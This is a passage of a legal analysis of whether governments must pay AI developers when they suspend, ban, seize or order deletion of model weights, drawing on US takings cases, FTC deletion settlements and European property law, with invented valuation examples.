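*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) also helps the government. The government had banned traders from selling Native American artefacts that contained eagle feathers, although the traders had acquired them before federal law protected the birds. The ban removed nearly all the artefacts' market value, but the Supreme Court denied compensation because the traders could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them. The Court also considered the loss of future profits a weak basis for a takings claim. A ban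 on releasing a model resembles this ban on sales if the developer can still use the model.

Andrew and Elizabeth Yancey won compensation. In November 1983 they bought about 3,300 turkeys in Virginia to produce hatching eggs for customers in other states. After an outbreak of avian flu, the Department of Agriculture imposed a quarantine that stopped them from shipping birds or eggs out of Virginia. They learned about it from a newspaper the day before it took effect. Tests found no disease in their flock, but they could not find another market, and keeping the birds cost up to $1,800 a week. They sold the flock for meat for $20,887, a loss of 77%.

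In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit accepted that a poultry quarantine was a proper public health measure but still required the government to compensate the Yanceys. They had bought their turkeys to sell eggs out of state, could not have foreseen the quarantine, and had no other worthwhile use for the birds. The court distinguished an earlier case in which farmers sought payment over the grain embargo against the Soviet Union, because those farmers could sell their grain elsewhere.

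The same court reached the opposite result over eggs from Rose Acre, a large producer in Indiana. Investigators had traced salmonella outbreaks that made more than 400 people ill to three of its farms, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Uneasy over eggs*. For 25 months, Rose Acre had to sell eggs from one or more of those farms to pasteurising plants, at a lower price than ordinary eggs. The trial court twice awarded the company millions of dollars, but on appeal the Federal Circuit reversed the second award in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009).

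The two sides in *Rose Acre* used the same financial data to describe very different losses. The restrictions reduced the eggs' value by 10.6%, but the trial court calculated a 219% fall in profit because Rose Acre had gone from a small profit to a loss. The Federal Circuit explained why profit can mislead, using the example of an item that costs $3 to make and a regulation that lowers its price to $3. The owner loses all of its profit whether the item previously sold for $5 or $3.02, but the value falls by 40% in the first case and by less than 1% in the second.

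AI developers can expect the same objection if they calculate their losses as a percentage of profit. A developer may spend so much on research and computing that it makes little or no profit, and the percentage then means nothing. The developer would do better to estimate what a buyer would have paid for the model before and after the order.

*Rose Acre* also supports measuring the loss against the affected model rather than the developer's whole business. The court measured the loss against all the eggs from the three affected farms during the restrictions. It rejected the company's attempt to count only the restricted hen houses, but it also left out the company's six other farms.

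A developer might go further and compare a day's access to its model with a day's eggs, so that a suspension destroys all the output of the days it covers. The government could persuasively answer that eggs are separate goods that spoil, whereas the same weights can answer questions again as soon as the suspension ends. *Tahoe-Sierra* is a better guide to an asset that survives the restriction.

### Pandemic closures

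Governments closed many thousands of businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, and owners who sued for compensation generally lost. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that the governor's order closing businesses he did not consider life-sustaining was not a taking. It relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* and reasoned that the closure was temporary and protected public health. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a takings claim by a tanning salon in Columbus, Mississippi.

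These cases are a serious obstacle to a claim over a short suspension. The salon's owner had done nothing wrong, had no income from tanning during the closure and still received no compensation.

Landlords have had more success challenging eviction bans because they can argue that the government physically took their property, like the landlords in *Darby*. Federal appeals courts disagree about this argument. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the conflict, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissenting, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won’t Be Taking on This Takings Case* reports.

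### What separates the Yanceys from the owners who lost

The size of the loss alone does not explain the results. The Yanceys won compensation after losing 77% of their flock's value. In older cases, the Supreme Court had denied compensation for a 75% loss and for an 87.5% loss caused by a ban on making bricks in part of Los Angeles. The Federal Circuit declined to treat those figures as a minimum for compensation.

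The source of the danger matters more. Rose Acre's farms were linked to illness, while the Yanceys had healthy birds and suffered losses because other people's birds were sick. Most of the unsuccessful owners could also still earn some money from their property, or could expect to reopen fairly soon.

A developer whose model has a proven jailbreak is closer to Rose Acre, particularly if the restrictions end once it fixes the problem. If the government banned every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power after one of them caused an accident, a developer whose model had passed every test could argue that it resembles the Yanceys. It would still need to show a severe loss and explain why it could not have expected the ban.

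### What the owner should have expected

A 2026 decision on earthquakes near Niles, Ohio, shows how much an owner's warnings can hurt its claim. AWMS leased land there in 2011 to dispose of wastewater from oil and gas drilling by injecting it underground. It already knew that such wells could cause earthquakes, and it warned potential investors that an earthquake could lead the state to suspend its wells. It then spent about $5.6 million on the site without testing for fault lines.

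After two small earthquakes in the summer of 2014, the state suspended both wells. It let one restart within weeks but kept the other closed until May 2021. An appeals court ordered the state to pay, partly because officials had "stonewalled" the company's plans for restarting the well. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. AWMS Water Solutions, L.L.C. v. Mertz* (2026) unanimously reversed that ruling. It drew on earlier Federal Circuit decisions, which ask three questions about an owner's expectations:

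- Was the industry highly regulated?
- Did the owner know about the problem that led to the restriction?
- Could it reasonably have anticipated such a restriction when it acquired the property?

AWMS had foreseen that the state might close its wells permanently, so the court did not count the officials' unhelpfulness during a shorter closure as a surprise. The state had acted to protect the public and did not have to wait for a larger earthquake. AWMS put its economic loss at more than $13.2 million, but the lower court had accepted evidence that it was between $201,150 and $359,573. The Ohio justices later refused to reconsider, according to The Business Journal's *Ohio Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Injection Well Ruling*.

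The decision does not bind the Court of Federal Claims, but the government would certainly cite it. AI developers publish detailed warnings about what their models might do, and companies that raise money from investors usually describe the risk of regulation. A warning that officials might suspend a model after a security failure would closely resemble the one AWMS gave, while a vague sentence about changing laws should count for much less.

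### The argument over TikTok

TikTok argued that the 2024 law requiring its sale or removal was a taking as well as a restraint on speech. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected the takings claim that December. TikTok had said the law would leave it with nothing in the United States, but the court answered that ByteDance could sell the business. China's export rules might keep the recommendation algorithm out of the sale, but the court attributed that obstacle to China. ByteDance could still sell TikTok's other code, user base and brand. The Supreme Court reviewed only the speech issue.

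A takings lawyer's blog, inversecondemnation (2024), expresses unease about the idea that owners must give up their property to avoid a taking. It also notes that TikTok had claimed only a total loss under *Lucas*. Nobody had asked the court to apply *Penn Central*, so the case leaves open whether a ban on a digital service might require payment under that test.

TikTok would have had a reasonable argument on the first factor. The United States cannot ban an app in other countries, so a court could treat the American business as the whole property and find that a ban destroyed nearly all of its value. The case against payment rests on the second factor. Governments have used embargoes and import bans for centuries, so a foreign company, or an American company that trades abroad, should expect them.

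The Federal Circuit has accepted similar reasoning. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), engineers lost their contracts in Libya when President Reagan imposed sanctions. The court refused compensation because relations between the United States and Libya were already deteriorating when the engineers signed. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), companies had spent more than $200 million, with the government's encouragement, on a plant in South Carolina to reprocess nuclear fuel. Later administrations prevented it from operating because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and the court again refused compensation.

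On this view, national security and the danger posed by property are reasons an owner should have expected regulation, not automatic exceptions to the Takings Clause. If an owner had little reason to expect to avoid regulation, that should outweigh even a total loss. Otherwise the government would have to compensate drug dealers whenever it banned a new drug. The government would still have to identify a particular security concern and explain how the ban addressed it.

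This is a strong argument against paying ByteDance. It is weaker against an American developer that sells mainly to Americans, because an order stopping those sales does not look much like an import ban. *Allied-General* is the more worrying precedent for such a developer, because it involved a domestic facility and money that the government had encouraged the companies to spend.

If owners' expectations alone decided whether compensation was due, officials could also reduce what they owe by threatening to regulate. The Supreme Court rejected an extreme version of that rule in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). It held that a man who acquired coastal land after the state restricted building on it could still bring a takings claim, because otherwise a state could escape the Takings Clause by waiting for property to change hands.

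### An invented example

Suppose a developer worth $60 billion has a model worth $6 billion that earns $10 million a day after running costs. In the first case, officials suspend the model for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline in June 2026. In the second, they permanently ban its public release but allow the developer to use it internally, a use worth $1.5 billion. The dollar figures are invented.

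| | 19-day suspension | Permanent ban on public release |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $190 million | $4.5 billion |
| Share of the model's value | About 3% | 75% |
| Share of the company's value | About 0.3% | 7.5% |

The developer would almost certainly receive nothing for the suspension. Its loss is large in dollars but much smaller in percentage terms than Rose Acre's. At $10 million a day, the loss would take about 64 days to reach Rose Acre's 10.6% and 462 days to reach the Yanceys' 77%.

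Those calculations assume that customers come back. If the suspension permanently reduced the model's earnings by a tenth, the total loss would rise to about 13% of its value. The developer would need evidence that customers left because of the suspension rather than because a rival had released a better product. The government would also argue that lost customers are a side effect of the order, and takings law generally does not compensate for side effects.

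The character of the order would also favour the government if officials had good evidence of a danger and lifted the suspension promptly after a fix. The developer could reply that officials had singled it out while competitors sold equally capable models. Rose Acre, by contrast, faced rules that covered the whole egg industry. Unequal treatment would strengthen the developer's case on the third factor, but probably not enough to succeed when the loss is only 3%.

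The permanent ban is a much closer case. *Lucas* would not apply, even if it covers weights, because a quarter of the value remains. If the court measured the loss against the whole company, it would be a modest 7.5% and the developer would probably lose. If the court measured it against the model alone, the loss would be almost as severe as the Yanceys'. The government would point to the traders in *Andrus*, who lost the right to sell their artefacts but kept them. The developer could answer that it trained the model to sell access, and that internal use would never repay the cost.

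The result might then depend on when the developer invested. A developer that invested before the June 2026 order could cite Commerce's advice on cloud software and the executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government intervention had previously led to the suspension of general access to a model. The government would reply that everyone in the industry knew powerful models could help attackers and that officials were already discussing controls. But a developer could know that some regulation might come without expecting a permanent ban.

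A developer that started training after June 2026 would have a harder time winning compensation. It would have known about that order, BIS's later warning to other developers and the bills in Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government's vetting of advanced models was clearly "not voluntary at all". A court could reasonably find that the developer had accepted the risk of being suspended for as long as its safeguards failed.

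The developer did not necessarily accept the risk of a permanent ban on a model with working safeguards. Commerce lifted the June controls once Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, so developers could reasonably expect that fixing a problem would restore access. The developer would have its best claim if a ban stayed in force after its model passed the government's own tests. Officials could reduce the risk of having to pay by stating what the developer must fix and reviewing the ban once it has done so.

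## Orders to destroy or hand over weights, and how much would be owed

The government usually owes nothing for a short suspension, but it must normally pay when it takes property from its owner, however small the loss. A developer is therefore more likely to win compensation for an order to hand over or destroy its weights than for any other kind of shutdown order. To avoid paying, the government would have to rely on an exception for dangerous property, emergencies, wrongdoing or limits that already applied to the owner.

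### Seized coal mines and reserved raisins

In May 1943 the government took over coal mines across the country to prevent a strike. The Pewee Coal Company had to run its mine as the government's agent, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a taking, although the government controlled the mine for less than six months. The government had to pay $2,241 for losses from a wage increase it had imposed. The gold mine owners in *Central Eureka*, who had to stop work for more than two years, received nothing because officials never took possession of their mines.

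The Court explained the distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep raisin prices stable, the government required growers to set aside 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next. It could sell those raisins or give them away, and growers received only any profit left over. When the Horne family turned away the government's trucks, officials fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

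The government found it strange that the Hornes objected when they accepted that it could ban the sale of the same raisins without automatically owing compensation. The Court agreed that a ban could cost a grower just as much, but said that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends" and that people do not expect the government to physically take their belongings, even if they expect it to regulate them. The Court also noted that the Takings Clause was probably a response to armies seizing supplies during the Revolutionary War.

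The *Penn Central* factors therefore do not apply once the government has physically appropriated property. The government might have to pay for seizing a model worth $5 million but owe nothing for a restriction that costs another developer $500 million. This gives it a financial reason to leave the weights with the developer and restrict their use.

### Copying and deleting a file

If officials remove the only copy of a model, the developer can no longer possess, use or sell it. A court could easily compare this to the taking of the raisins, even though the model is a file.

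Copying is harder to classify because the developer still has the original. In *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston* (2021), a public university had posted a photographer's aerial picture of Houston on its website without permission. The Texas Supreme Court held that this was not automatically a taking, because the photographer kept his copyright. inversecondemnation's *Intellectual Property* reports a similar result in the First Circuit. Puerto Rico had used the likeness of the baseball player Roberto Clemente on licence plates, and the court rejected a physical takings claim by the owners of his trademark.

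Under *Monsanto*, a developer could lose its property in secret weights as soon as officials let a rival or a contractor use the government's copy, unlike the owner of a published photograph or a trademark. The government has a better case for not paying if officials only inspect the weights. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organisers onto farms was a physical taking, but said that requiring reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a permit generally is not. An agency that inspects weights under a licensing law and then erases its copy would probably owe nothing.

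It is also unclear whether the strict rule for physical takings covers intangible property. The Court of Federal Claims held that the rule could cover radio spectrum a company used under a federal licence. The government challenged that ruling on appeal, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*.

When the government orders a developer to delete its weights, it can argue that it has appropriated nothing because it never receives the property. It made this argument after ordering owners to surrender or destroy their bump stocks, which help a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The Court of Federal Claims rejected the argument in May 2025, in a ruling that inversecondemnation's *CFC* (2025) quotes at length. The court compared the order to the demand for raisins in *Horne*. In both cases the government threatened penalties for disobedience,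 so it did not need to send anyone to collect the property.

That is the better view, because the developer loses its model whether an official or one of its own engineers deletes it. But the ruling came from a trial court at an early stage of the case, and the Federal Circuit has not decided the question.

### Dangerous property

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, a few years before the state banned alcohol. The brewery was worth about $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a state does not take property when it bans a use that it considers harmful to public health, morals or safety. Such a ban is an exercise of the police power, the government's general power to protect the public.

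*Mugler* strongly supports a ban on running a dangerous model but gives less support to an order to delete it, because the Court emphasised that Mugler still controlled his property and could use it for lawful purposes.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered the Miller family to cut down their red cedars because the trees carried a fungus that was ruining nearby apple orchards. The cedars were healthy, and the family had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court ruled that Virginia could destroy the cedars to save apples, which the state considered more valuable to the public. The Millers received $100 for the cost of removing the trees and could keep the wood, but got nothing for the value of the standing trees.

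A government could argue that, like Virginia choosing between cedars and orchards, it had to choose between one company's weights and the hospitals that attackers might use them against. The comparison is strongest if the model would be dangerous wherever anyone kept it. But officials can often take a model offline and encrypt it, and Virginia had no similar way to isolate the cedars from the orchards. The developer would also be worse off than the family that owned the cedars, because the family still had the timber and the developer would have only empty disks.

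The government can sometimes avoid paying even for harmless property. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held an innocent company's medicines as evidence until they expired. In *Kam-Almaz v. United States* (2012), customs agents kept a traveller's laptop, and its hard drive failed in their custody, destroying business software. The Federal Circuit denied compensation in both cases because the officials had used the police power. Prosecutors who seized a model as evidence could cite these cases if it became obsolete before they returned it, but they would have more trouble explaining why they needed the developer's only copy.

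These precedents cannot mean that the government never has to pay when it acts for public safety. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit noted that the Supreme Court has said "public use" in the Takings Clause extends as far as the police power. If every use of that power were exempt from payment, it is hard to see what the government would ever have to pay for. The court left the problem unresolved, so a safety purpose alone may not excuse the government from paying for weights it orders deleted.

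### Emergencies and war

On 31 December 1941, with Japanese troops approaching Manila, the US Army destroyed several oil companies' terminals to keep them from the enemy. It later paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied further compensation by seven votes to two. It distinguished destroying property to deny it to an enemy from taking property for the army's own use, which does require payment.

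Musser suggests regulators might use a similar emergency argument to defend rules that make AI companies disclose information. The argument would apply more directly if hostile soldiers were about to capture a data centre, or if thieves were copying a model and officials could stop them only by erasing it. If officials instead gave the model to the military to use, *Caltex* would support the developer's claim for compensation, even in wartime.

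Courts have extended the rule to ordinary police emergencies. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), officers badly damaged a Texas woman's house while trying to capture an armed fugitive. The Fifth Circuit held that the Takings Clause did not require the city to pay because the damage was objectively necessary to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch called the question important and unsettled.

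Under that test, officials would have to show why deletion was necessary at that moment, and a belief that the model might be dangerous one day would not be enough. The facts that entitle a developer to a hearing before deletion would therefore also help it claim payment afterwards.

### Forfeiture

Tina Bennis owned a car jointly with her husband, who used it to have sex with a prostitute in Detroit. A Michigan court ordered the couple to forfeit the car as a public nuisance, and she received nothing for her share. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture 5–4, although she had not known what he was doing. It reasoned that the government need not pay for property it has lawfully acquired through a power other than eminent domain (the power to buy property without the owner's consent).

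The federal computer crime law allows forfeiture of property used to break into computers. If a developer deliberately built a model for that purpose and attacked a bank with it, the government could seek the weights without paying for them. If a customer carried out the attack through a hosted service, the developer would be more like Tina Bennis, but better protected, because since 2000 Congress has let innocent owners keep their property in most federal civil forfeiture cases. A developer could use this defence if it had not known about the attack, or had done everything reasonable to stop it once it found out.

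Officials also cannot impose a forfeiture through a shutdown letter alone. They need a statute that covers the conduct and, if the owner contests the case, proof in court. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines limits forfeitures that punish the owner, which could matter if a model worth billions played a minor part in one customer's crime.

### Limits built into ownership: the bump-stock cases

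Owners are not entitled to compensation for losing a right they never had. After a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people in 2017, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) classified the devices as machine guns. Congress had banned possession of new machine guns in 1986, so owners who had not destroyed or surrendered their bump stocks by 26 March 2019 faced prosecution.

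Roy McCutchen and a Kentucky gun shop destroyed their bump stocks and sued for compensation. They accepted that the ATF had correctly interpreted the law as banning the devices. The Federal Circuit held that this defeated their claim, because the ban was older than their bump stocks and so they had never had a right to keep them. ATF letters between 2008 and 2017 had said bump stocks were legal, but the agency's handbook warned that it might correct such letters. inversecondemnation questioned an earlier ruling in the case, asking why McCutchen should bear the cost alone if the public had come to see bump stocks as too dangerous.

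Other owners challenged the rule itself, including Michael Cargill, who surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that bump stocks are not machine guns, so the ATF had no power to ban them. In September 2024, owners who had lost a compensation claim in a related case, *Modern Sportsman*, persuaded the Court of Federal Claims to reopen the case.

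Slide Fire, which made the devices, joined that case and also filed its own suit, three weeks before the sixth anniversary of the rule's effective date. It said it had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth between $350 and $1,200 each, which would come to between about $30 million and $102 million. On 5 June 2026, Judge Loren Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, allowed most of its claims to continue:

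- Slide Fire could seek compensation for the bump stocks. Under *Darby*, the rule counted as authorised even though it was unlawful.
- It could seek the cost of destroying them, because the ATF had refused to take them and so saved that expense. This is an illegal exaction claim, which recovers money that the government unlawfully made someone pay.
- It could argue that the rule had taken its patents by making them useless, but could not recover lost revenue.

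Smith also thought the *Lucas* rule on total loss could apply to intangible property, and treated the ban as permanent, even though it eventually ended, because the ATF had intended it to be permanent. Both points would help a developer if officials tried to ban its model permanently. But Smith had to assume that Slide Fire's allegations were true, and other judges need not follow the ruling. Its reasoning on patents is particularly open to challenge, since a patent does not give its owner a right to sell the invention.

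An owner who claims compensation normally accepts that the government's order was lawful. Under *McCutchen*, a developer that does so may also have to accept that it never had the right to keep its property, which would defeat the claim. This risk is greatest when the order enforces a specific law that was in force before the developer trained its model. If Congress banned possession of superintelligence and a company later built one, the company would probably have no claim when officials ordered the system destroyed.

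A broad power to protect national security should not have the same effect. The Federal Circuit stressed that Congress had defined machine guns by how they work, and distinguished older cases in which a law gave an agency only general authority to regulate in the future. The export-control provisions behind the June 2026 order leave much more to officials' judgment and do not specifically prohibit owning a model. Relying on Commerce's advice on cloud software is riskier for a developer, because an agency could try to disown that advice as the ATF disowned its letters.

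### Models that companies have already deleted

Several companies have deleted AI models under settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy law. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement, which the FTC proposed in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete former users' photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

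In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* describes a $1.5 million penalty and an order to delete the children's data and any algorithms derived from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the government had not alleged that Kurbo had trained any such algorithms. The order may therefore not have destroyed any models.

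The FTC has since become less willing to demand deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The day he spoke, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion, although OkCupid had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai. The agency has also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which makes AI writing software, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

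Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted three million OKCupid photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Clarifai did this even though the FTC had not accused it of any wrongdoing.

None of these deletions created a duty to pay. Everalbum and WW agreed to the terms to settle allegations that they had broken the law. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra's statement that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Clarifai deleted its models without an order against it. If officials had ordered the deletion, Clarifai would have had a better argument for payment than Everalbum, though the government would reply that Clarifai had no right to keep the benefit of photos that OkCupid should never have shared.

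The FTC settlements show that companies can carry out deletion orders. But they are poor evidence that the government can impose such an order without compensation on a developer that trained its model lawfully and refuses to settle.

Copyright owners have asked for much larger models to be destroyed. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of ChatGPT. According to Local News Matters, that would mean deleting models such as GPT-4 and their training data. *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) discusses the request alongside the FTC's remedy. Copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them, but the newspaper would have to prove infringement and persuade the judge that the law covers an entire model.

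*News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the case was still awaiting trial and the news outlets were asking the judge to sanction OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence. On 1 September the United States (2026) warned the court that a mistaken ruling on fair use, the main defence to copyright claims over AI training, would hold back creative and scientific progress. A settlement can also leave the models intact. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy pirated book files, but not its models.

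If a judge ordered OpenAI to delete a model, the government would not owe OpenAI compensation, because the judge would be enforcing the newspaper's existing rights and OpenAI never had a right to keep infringing copies. Congress could not require deletion without compensation merely by declaring all models infringing after developers had lawfully trained them.

### What counts as the owner's loss

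If no exception applies, the government owes the market value of what it took, which is the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Courts measure this by what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. If the military copied a model and found it very useful, the developer could still receive little as long as it kept its own copy, its trade secret and its customers.

Market value is hard to prove because developers rarely sell a leading model's weights. The cost of training is a poor substitute, since a company can spend $500 million on a model that nobody wants. A court would probably ask an expert to estimate the income a buyer could expect from the weights and compare it with the cost of building an equivalent. Musser thinks courts would be less likely to second-guess the value if the law required arbitration first.

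The owner usually cannot be paid for lost business on top of the price of the property. When the government bought the Mitchell family's land for a weapons testing ground, it paid for the land but not for the corn-canning business they could no longer run. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Mitchell v. United States* (1925). A developer can use a model's expected income to show what a buyer would pay for the weights, but it cannot claim the same income again as lost profit.

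In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court also required the government to pay for any loss in a company's going-concern value, the extra value of a working business with regular customers. The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years during and after the Second World War. The company had no other plant and had to stop serving its customers. The Court treated this differently from an ordinary purchase of land because the Army had taken over the whole plant temporarily, leaving the owner no practical way to move its business elsewhere.

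A developer could rely on *Kimball* if officials took over its hosted service and ran it. If officials only deleted one model, the developer would still have its staff, brand and customer accounts, and could offer those customers another model. The government would then argue that *Mitchell* was the closer precedent.

A buyer would not pay for income it could not lawfully earn. If a fifth of a model's revenue came from customers whom sanctions law barred the developer from serving, an expert valuing the model should exclude that fifth. A known security flaw would also lower the price. But officials should not be able to reduce the compensation by announcing that they plan to delete the model, because courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself. A developer would argue that the court should also ignore any loss of value from a sales ban that officials imposed a week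 before deletion, and the court would have to decide whether the ban had an independent justification.

The owner also receives interest from the date of the taking until payment, and that interest can become a large part of the award. The *Modern Sportsman* owners sued in March 2019 and still had no final decision in June 2026.

### Another invented example

Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and would probably keep doing so for another 270 days before becoming obsolete. If officials delete every copy and the developer cannot replace the model, it loses 270 × $10 million, or $2.7 billion, in revenue, before discounting and subtracting running costs.

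Now suppose it can train an equivalent model for $1 billion in 120 days. It loses $1.2 billion in income while it waits, so its total loss is $2.2 billion. The new model then earns $1.5 billion in the remaining 150 days. A buyer with the same option would not pay more than $2.2 billion for the original weights, since replacing them would be cheaper. Retraining only makes sense if the original had more than 220 days of sales left, because with less time the new model would earn less than the $1 billion it cost.

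Discounting at 10% a year makes little difference over such a short period, reducing $2.7 billion to about $2.6 billion. Running costs matter more. If they take up 30% of income, the two methods give almost the same answer, with the model's remaining earnings worth $1.89 billion and retraining and waiting costing $1.84 billion.

The government would also object to including the $1.2 billion earned during the wait, calling it lost business under *Mitchell*, and would offer only the $1 billion cost of retraining. The developer should answer that a buyer would pay extra for a model that is ready today. That seems right economically, but more than half of the claim could still be disputed.

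A proven danger would reduce the amount owed. Suppose the original model had a flaw that would have taken 60 days and $100 million to fix, and that a retrained model would not have it. A buyer could then expect $2 billion from the original, which is 210 days of income minus the cost of the repair. The buyer could still gain $500 million by retraining instead, so the original weights would be worth at most $1.5 billion. If nobody could make the model safe and the law validly forbade every use of it, its market value would be close to zero.

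| What happens | Calculation | Loss before discounting and running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy deleted, no replacement possible | 270 days × $10 million | $2.7 billion |
| Every copy deleted, developer retrains | $1 billion + 120 days × $10 million | $2.2 billion |
| As above, but the original had a flaw that needed fixing | $2 billion − $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Sealed copy returned after 60 days | 60 days × $10 million | $600 million |
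| No safe or lawful use | No income for a buyer | About zero |

A sealed copy saves the developer the cost of retraining if the developer gets it back soon enough. If a custodian returned the weights after 60 days, the developer would have lost at most $600 million in income, and a court might treat this as an ordinary suspension and award nothing. The developer's best argument would be that officials had taken possession of its only copy, as the Army did with the laundry in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States*, and so owed rent for those 60 days. Getting the copy back after 270 days would save the developer little, because the model would be obsolete by then.

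If the developer won the full $2.2 billion, 4% annual interest would add nearly $700 million over seven years, which is about how long the bump-stock owners have been waiting.

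## The same claims in Europe and under investment treaties

European judges ask whether an order that interferes with property has a legal basis, serves the public interest and strikes a fair balance between the public and the owner. They rarely treat compensation as a separate question, so an order that would be fair with compensation may be unlawful without it. A developer headquartered anywhere can raise this argument against a national authority or the European Union.

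### Property under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including every EU member, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Article 1 of its first Protocol protects the "possessions" of people and companies. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has applied it to trade marks and to the customers a business has built up, but not to income that a company only hopes to earn. An AI model's secret weights would almost certainly count as possessions.

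The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving owners of property and controlling how they use it. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the Duke of Westminster's trustees challenged a law that let tenants buy their homes. They lost, but the court said a state that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, and may pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. When a state only controls use, compensation is one factor in deciding whether it struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights.

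Delay can also upset that balance. Stockholm kept permits to expropriate two properties in force for 23 and 8 years, and the owners could not build in the meantime. They still owned the land and could in theory sell it, but the Strasbourg court found a violation in *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982) because they could neither get the period shortened nor claim compensation. A developer could cite the case against a "temporary" suspension that has no end date or review.

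An order to destroy weights looks like a deprivation of property, but a government would cite *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) to argue that it only controls use. Police had seized more than a thousand copies of a book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex, and magistrates ordered them destroyed as obscene. The publisher lost the books permanently, but the Strasbourg court treated the destruction as a control on use because a domestic court had lawfully found the books dangerous to the public. If officials order a deletion on their own judgment, the government has no such court finding to rely on.

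Owners who break safety rules have a weaker claim to payment. ECHR Case Law's *Slaughter of diseased animals* summarises a 2019 case in which Belgium refused to compensate a company for the slaughter of 253 cattle with brucellosis. Belgian law excluded compensation because the company had repeatedly broken animal health rules, and the Strasbourg court found no violation.

### The EU Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to EU institutions, and to national authorities when they carry out EU law such as the AI Act. Article 17 requires fair compensation "in good time" for anyone who loses their possessions in the public interest. It also allows the law to regulate how property is used, but does not mention compensation for that.

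The difference mattered to Sātiņi-S, a Latvian company that could not plant cranberries on protected peatland. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice interprets concept of compensation payments*, the EU's highest court held that Article 17 did not entitle the company to compensation, because the planting ban did not intolerably infringe its property right. A European ban on a model would usually resemble the cranberry ban more than an expropriation, because the developer would keep its weights and could still sell access outside Europe.

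The Charter also grants procedural rights. Under Article 41, EU institutions must hear a company before taking an individual measure against it, give reasons for the measure and let the company see its file. EU courts have developed a similar right to be heard by national authorities when they apply EU law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court.

### Who can order an AI product off the European market

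The AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots or tools for screening job applicants, from the general-purpose models that many of them run on.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* sets out how national authorities can act against AI systems. An authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the company must fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A company that fails to do so faces a provisional ban in that country. Other national authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the Act treats the ban as justified.

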